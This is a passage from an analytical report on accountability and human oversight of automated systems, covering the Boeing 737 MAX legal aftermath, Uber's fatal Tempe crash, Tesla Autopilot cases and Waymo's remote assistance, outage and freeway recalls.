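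Some criticism of the pilots is fair, particularly of the captain who did not mention the cutout switches in his report. The two crews who died are closer to Elish's moral crumple zone, since they had a working override but not the information they needed to use it well. In October 2019, the FAA revoked the repair certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt Lion Air's sensor, after finding that the company had not kept proper records or shown that it had the equipment and trained staff for its work.

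The criminal case against Boeing was about deception, not the design of MCAS. In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

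The case then went on for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records the main steps:

- In October 2022, the trial court ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the relatives who brought the claim, which made them crime victims with a right to be heard.
- In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for preventing fraud.
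- Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal that December.
- In May 2025, the two sides signed an agreement not to prosecute at all.
- On November 6, 2025, the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request.

The rejection ended up helping Boeing. Part of the judge's objection concerned diversity policies (Fortune, 2025). During the six months of renegotiation that followed, a new administration ended those policies, and the deal no longer included a guilty plea. In return for the dismissal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and its own safety and quality measures.

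Some of the families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case that May. Boeing has therefore paid heavily and admitted misconduct without being convicted of a crime.

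The families have had more success in civil court, mostly through settlements on undisclosed terms. *Boeing Settles Ethiopian Air Case Ahead Of $28M Verdict* (Wood, 2025) describes a jury award of more than $28 million to the estate of a United Nations scientist, although the parties had already settled. *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (CP24, 2026) reports two more jury awards, $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo in May 2026 and $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan that August. Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had also led the appeal in the criminal case. Her lawyer said she wanted accountability from a jury and would not accept money from Boeing directly.

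The FAA has been held accountable mostly by having to explain its decisions to Congress and several outside reviews. When it examined the redesigned software, it made every finding of compliance itself. In September 2019, the NTSB asked for a broader change because manufacturers could still use the same assumptions about pilots to certify other aircraft. It recommended that any manufacturer counting on pilots to respond immediately to a failure first consider every alert the failure might set off.

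## Cars that rely on a human driver: Uber in Tempe and Tesla Autopilot

Boeing assumed that pilots would correct its software within about four seconds. Companies that put partly automated cars on the road have made similar assumptions about drivers, who have far less training than pilots and usually have nobody in the next seat to help. Uber tested cars that it hoped would eventually need no driver, and it put an employee behind the wheel to correct their mistakes. Tesla sells Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to watch the road the whole time.

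### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's own data:

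| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as "other", an unknown object, and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 | It reclassifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle |
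| 1.5 | It returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, too late to steer around, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

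The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber knew people crossed in such places. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

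### Why the car didn't brake

Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or a very abrupt change in braking, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the crash within those limits; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

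Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, because in 25 of the 37 other crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars since September 2016, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although that can happen for many reasons.

But the crash that the software treated as unavoidable was unavoidable only within the limits Uber had set. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. At 0.92 g it needed about 68 feet to stop, plus a little more while the brakes took hold. Full braking at that moment would probably have led to a slow collision or none.

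The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

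Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. By the time Uber resumed testing that December, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking commands would take priority, so the factory system could stay on.

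### The operator and the phone

With the other safeguards off or delayed, Uber was relying on Vasquez. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Vasquez looked down towards the centre console about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

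The Uber safety driver spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment, she would have had about a one-in-three chance of not looking at the road.

About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had reacted equally quickly before the crash, an alert at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late for her to prevent it. Volvo's warning would have given her more time, but still less than three seconds.

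Uber had also weakened its human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras facing the operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. Uber therefore had good evidence before the crash that some operators weren't paying attention. It dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

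### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The NTSB attributes Vasquez's distraction partly to *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Researchers have also found automation complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aircraft accidents.

Driver complacency can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them. That leaves one uncorrected error every 100,000 miles. If better software reduces the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. A company that assumes the driver will stay equally alert would expect the car to be ten times safer. These numbers are invented, and a real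 improvement in the software might easily outweigh the loss of attention.

None of this fully excuses Vasquez. People's minds often wander after many uneventful trips, but she chose to play a television show at work, and Uber's policy prohibited using a phone while driving.

### What happened to Vasquez and Uber

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The board investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not determine legal fault.

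The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so a prosecutor from another county, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no detailed reasons. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

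Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records did not show this.

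The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all shared responsibility, according to 12News. Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone, because she had a working brake pedal and enough time to use it. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the removal of the second operator, and prosecutors charged only her.

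### Where Autopilot can be used

Uber had one hard limit that Tesla lacked. Operators could switch on its software only on routes the company had mapped. This kept the car within part of its *operating domain*, the places and conditions in which a system is designed or permitted to work. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot was designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the lane markings were clear enough.

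In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB then recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect and alert an inattentive driver. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. The other five carmakers described what they were doing or planned to do about driver attention. Tesla did not formally respond to either recommendation, and the board's chair was still complaining about this four years later, according to Associated Press' *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

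During another investigation, Tesla argued that limits on the operating domain don't apply to a driver-assistance system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

But a second crash, much like the one at Williston, shows how little Autopilot did to make sure drivers paid attention. On March 1, 2019, a man was driving to work in Delray Beach, Florida, on a highway with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), he switched on Autopilot's steering 9.9 seconds before his car hit a truck crossing the road. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died.

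Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. It had detected none for the last 7.7 seconds, but at 69 mph it would have given its first warning only after about 25 seconds, when the car would have travelled nearly half a mile. Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic.

Autopilot would not have been steering in Delray Beach if Tesla had restricted it to the roads named in its manual. The NTSB pointed out that cars like these could already identify the type of road they were on. Dobbe similarly concludes from the Williston crash that Tesla must either ensure the vision system reliably detects a crossing truck or confine it to places where failing to detect one isn't dangerous.

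Restricting the systems to certain roads would not have prevented every crash, since drivers also get distracted on highways. The Tempe crash happened on a mapped route at a permitted speed. A Tesla driver who died in Mountain View, California, in 2018 was on a freeway, and the NTSB identified driver distraction as a safety issue in that crash too. The board therefore wanted better attention monitoring as well as limits on where the systems could be used.

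### The regulator changes its mind

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States and, unlike the NTSB, can order recalls. In January 2017 it found that Tesla had properly considered the risk of distraction when it designed Autopilot. A writer at Robohub (2017) was surprised, because the agency had recently warned another company, comma.ai, that it wasn't enough to say that drivers remained responsible. NHTSA also told the NTSB that it did not plan to check whether carmakers restricted systems like Autopilot to suitable roads, but would act if it found a defect.

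In December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Weaker monitoring might be enough for a car whose system works only on suitable highways, but Tesla placed few restrictions on where drivers could use Autopilot, so it needed stronger monitoring.

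A later NHTSA investigation cast doubt on Tesla's claim that the driver decides where the system should operate. It examined crashes in glare, fog and dust involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which drivers must also supervise. The agency said that drivers in the crashes that prompted the investigation might not have known they were supposed to decide where to use the system.

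### The case for keeping a driver in charge

A person can recognise dangers that nobody programmed the car to handle. Almost any attentive driver would have recognised a woman pushing a bicycle, whereas Uber's software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle and as an unknown object. Because people and software make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's errors.

Supervision can also work for long periods. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A test car hit something in only two of the 37 earlier incidents, and one of those happened when an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. Restricting a system to certain roads also deprives attentive drivers of its assistance on all other roads.

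This is a good argument for supervision if companies can keep drivers attentive. After Tempe, Uber put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect on attention.

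Tesla's recall offers a rough test of stronger warnings. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* gives the types of crash that NHTSA identified before the recall, and a later letter from NHTSA lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
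| The driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| The car lost its grip on the road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

In the 211 earlier frontal crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If the new warnings had mainly prevented crashes of this kind, the share of such crashes should have fallen, but it didn't. But twenty crashes are too few to rule out a moderate improvement, and the figures don't show whether all three types became rarer per mile. They are also weak evidence about monitoring that uses better sensors or gives earlier warnings.

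### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

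Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lead lawyer argued that even the name Autopilot showed that the company was willing to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The jury also heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system. Tesla blamed McGee's negligence rather than any defect in the car. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the speed.

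In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

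Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than" supported it, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. That July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla:

- Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.
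- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

The business groups have a point that juries could set design standards case by case, after accidents, with little warning to manufacturers. But Tesla had some warning about this kind of risk, because the NTSB had recommended limits on Autopilot's use and better monitoring of drivers well before the crash.

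It is less clear that restricting Autopilot would have saved Benavides. McGee might not have reached for his phone if he had known he was steering, or he might have reached for it anyway and crashed sooner.

### How people divide the blame

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested how people assign blame in such cases. Participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver controlled the car, and a second driver was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined these two ratings, and also combined the ratings for the car and its manufacturer.

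In a *bad intervention*, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver made the mistake, and blamed people and machines about equally.

In a *missed intervention*, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both make a mistake. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in one study and 13 in another. In the second study, the machine's average rating was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a person was supposed to supervise it. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable doesn't explain the difference.

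The effect disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Written stories also leave out much of what a jury hears, such as how a company advertised its car or trained its operators.

In Tempe, the software didn't brake in time, and Vasquez didn't intervene in time either. Human drivers can also intervene badly. In 2026, federal investigators said that the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a house and killed a woman had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that this suggests the self-driving software wasn't at fault.

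Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when a human had also made a mistake, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. The Benavides jury did assign twice as much responsibility to McGee as to Tesla, as one might expect from the experiments. But it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which does not seem lenient.

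## Driverless taxis: automatic stops, remote help and the Waymo recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no one on board can catch the software's mistakes or share the blame for them. Instead, Waymo limits where and when its cars drive, programs them to pull over when they can't continue, and employs remote staff who respond when the software requests help.

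### Where the cars drive and how they stop

Tesla argued that the driver decides where Autopilot should operate. Waymo has to make that decision itself, and because it owns all the cars, it can change the operating domain for the whole fleet at once. Until November 2026, it allowed freeway trips only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

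Waymo also responds to faults by restricting where and when its cars drive. It reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. It had no software remedy yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had these changes by April 20. The changes made the cars less likely to encounter deep water, but no better at handling it.

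The usual safe state for a driverless car is parked off the road, which the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Waymo programs its cars to pull over after a collision. Cars that lose contact with remote staff can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) adds that a car may stop where it is if the software determines that this is safest. Some cars then resume by themselves, and others have to wait for roadside staff to collect them. A car waiting in a traffic lane is not very safe, since other vehicles may hit it or get stuck behind it.

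### What remote staff can and cannot do

Waymo described its remote staff in a letter of February 17, 2026, to Senator Edward Markey, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). They respond only when the software sends a request. Between the letter and *Fleet response*, Waymo says that they can:

- watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected;
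- answer a question, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close;
- mark a lane as closed, or ask the car to use a particular lane;
- propose a path around an obstacle.

Waymo's remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate the cars, and they do not watch them in case something goes wrong. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher monitors a flight throughout.

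Remote staff take seconds, on average, to answer a car's question, so they cannot help it avoid an imminent collision. The software keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. It can also reject their advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. When the letter was written, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff have more power and can, as a last resort, take direct control of a robotaxi at up to 10 mph.

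If remote advice doesn't get a Waymo moving, someone usually has to go to the car. At the scene of a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer had to move one himself. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get in, then nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo, to turn off the self-driving system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes, which is still slow for an emergency.

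Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, doubts that a car asking for help is really driving itself. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he criticizes the company's statement that its cars are responsible for their own driving "when in autonomous mode". Waymo would reply that the software always makes the final decision. This gives the software final authority over the remote adviser, the reverse of Boeing's rule for pilots.

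Waymo's software can reject a remote employee's advice, but this only protects people if the software detects that the advice is wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee.

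All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff help the cars. Waymo said the raw number of requests would reveal little about its software, since most requests are resolved without an answer. That's a fair point, but Waymo could instead have published the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on people, or what would happen if the people couldn't keep up.

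### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

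The cars were programmed to treat intersections with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. With so many lights out at once, these requests backed up, and the delayed answers sometimes added to the congestion.

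The confirmation check worked much like an approval prompt, so at least some of the cars that stopped had a workable rule for the intersection and were waiting for a person to confirm that they could apply it. Waymo had introduced the check out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road, and said it had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo has not published how many requests there were, how long they went unanswered or how many cars stalled. It blames the gridlock mainly on the outage, which is plausible when hundreds of signals fail, but the company has an interest in saying so.

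A queue like this can get out of hand quickly. Suppose *N* remote employees are available and each request takes *s* minutes. They can answer *N*/*s* requests a minute. If the cars send *λ* requests a minute and *λ* is larger than that, the backlog grows by

*λ* − *N*/*s*

requests every minute. In an invented example, 20 employees who take half a minute each can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, they keep up easily. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 requests are waiting and a new one will take about five minutes to reach the front.

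Two months after the outage, Waymo had about 70 remote employees on duty worldwide for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A ratio like that can work when cars need help rarely and for unrelated reasons. During a power cut, many cars need help for the same reason at the same time. Waymo could hire enough people for the worst day, but most of them would be idle on other days.

Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately. Stopping would have been reasonable for one car that could not determine how to proceed on an otherwise normal street, but many cars stopping in a city that already had too few working intersections added to the emergency.

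As the outage went on, Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it updated the whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional outages and can cross intersections where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and to keep updating its training for police and firefighters.

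The main change therefore shifted work from people to the software. This should shorten the queue for remote help in the next outage, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a car that has misread an intersection. Some intersections will be hard to read, such as those where police direct traffic by hand, as they did at some intersections during the San Francisco outage.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could be much worse than the outage, because it might block roads and cut the mobile network as well as the power. Cars that had lost contact with remote staff would then all have to find somewhere to pull over at the same time.

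### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones well before California banned the cars from freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix that April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

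According to the filing, the May events may have happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. On June 16, Waymo began installing software meant to recognise these zones better, give them more priority and slow the cars down in them. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

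The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that highway patrol cars sometimes weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while someone clears debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

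Several Waymo cars often made the same mistake within hours of each other. They run nearly the same software, so if one misreads a road closure, the next probably will too, whereas a human driver may well read a row of cones correctly after another driver has misread it.

Remote staff were poorly placed to prevent this because they respond to requests from the software, which doesn't request help with a lane closure it hasn't recognised. In June, Waymo had made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone, but that help comes after the car is already among the workers and equipment. On Interstate 280, a police officer intervened using a patrol car.

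### The ban and the two recalls

On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing. The DMV called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said they had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after the May incidents, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

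The order became public on November 17. It did not require Waymo to stop anywhere else, but the company said it had paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets and returned to human supervision in the car for freeway testing, with trained specialists behind the wheel.

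On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to the second recall. The car was following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and it then failed to stay stopped. A human driver who lost sight of the officer would normally assume that the last signal still applied.

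The responses to each problem were quite different:

| Problem | Software fix | Narrower operating domain | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Installed June 16 to 29 | Freeway restrictions in April, and again from May until June 25 | More remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Still missing on November 30 | No driverless freeway trips, by order in California and by Waymo's choice elsewhere | Specialists behind the wheel for freeway testing |
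| Police directing traffic | Completed November 6 | None reported | None reported |

The missing fix was therefore the one for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways as a substitute. Like removing any other capability, this is dependable, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

A software fix is much harder to check. The June update may have made incursions rarer, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after it, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. Its cars would stop for a bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations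 it knew of happened afterward.

The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban. It wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. It is reasonable to ask for more than an announcement of another completed update, since there have already been two rounds of restrictions and fixes in one year.

### The crash record

Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents suggest. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and Potter also gives Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. According to Fortune (2026), the 82% figure is based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

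The calculation compares two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' injury crashes per mile)

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes for every 1,000 that human drivers would have been in over the same distance. In the letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said that an earlier version of its statistics compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas. This is fairer than using a national average, because driving in central San Francisco is very different from driving on an empty rural road.

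Injury crashes are common enough that chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference over 270 million miles. The figure also counts crashes that other drivers caused, which works against Waymo. But it is the company's own analysis, and it has several limits:

- The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
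- Waymo can keep its cars away from floods and other conditions it considers too risky, while some human drivers carry on. A comparison by area alone would not remove this advantage.
- Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. Waymo's letter puts American road deaths at about 40,000 a year, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles, so average drivers would cover 270 million miles with only about three deaths.
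- Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles were probably on ordinary streets.

The record also leaves out incidents in which nobody crashed. The 11 closed-lane incidents would not appear in an injury count, nor would a car that blocked a street during the power cut. Both can still be dangerous. Road workers behind cones rely on traffic staying out, and 11 incursions without an injury are weak evidence that future ones would be harmless.

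So Waymo's cars could be far safer than human drivers overall and still pose an unacceptable risk to people working on freeways. The ban could also lead to some crashes if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, but nobody can reliably estimate how many without separate figures for freeways. The 82% figure also reflects the work of remote staff and the limits on where the cars go, so it doesn't measure how safe the software would be without them.

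### Who answers when nobody is driving

An ordinary traffic ticket goes to a driver, which is awkward when there isn't one. California dealt with part of this problem in Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which has to report it to the DMV. (The UK's approach is to make a licensed operator responsible.)

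The notice mainly gives the DMV a record of violations and, unlike a ticket, carries no set fine. The department's real power is over the permit. The freeway ban probably cost Waymo far more than traffic fines would have, and it targeted the only party able to change the software.

Federal agencies can also require Waymo to answer questions. NHTSA oversees the recalls and is investigating the school bus violations. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo owns the cars, wrote the software and runs the service, so it can't blame a careless customer, as Tesla blamed McGee.

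Waymo could still try to blame its remote staff. It says that it immediately decertifies an employee who makes a mistake and requires retraining before they return to live work. That may be sensible management, but an employee who sees one scene for a few seconds before moving on to another car has little control over what happens next. Waymo would also find it hard to argue that the employee was to blame, because it told a senator that its software remains in control and can refuse unsafe advice.

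## Automated trading: blocked orders and ignored warnings at Citigroup

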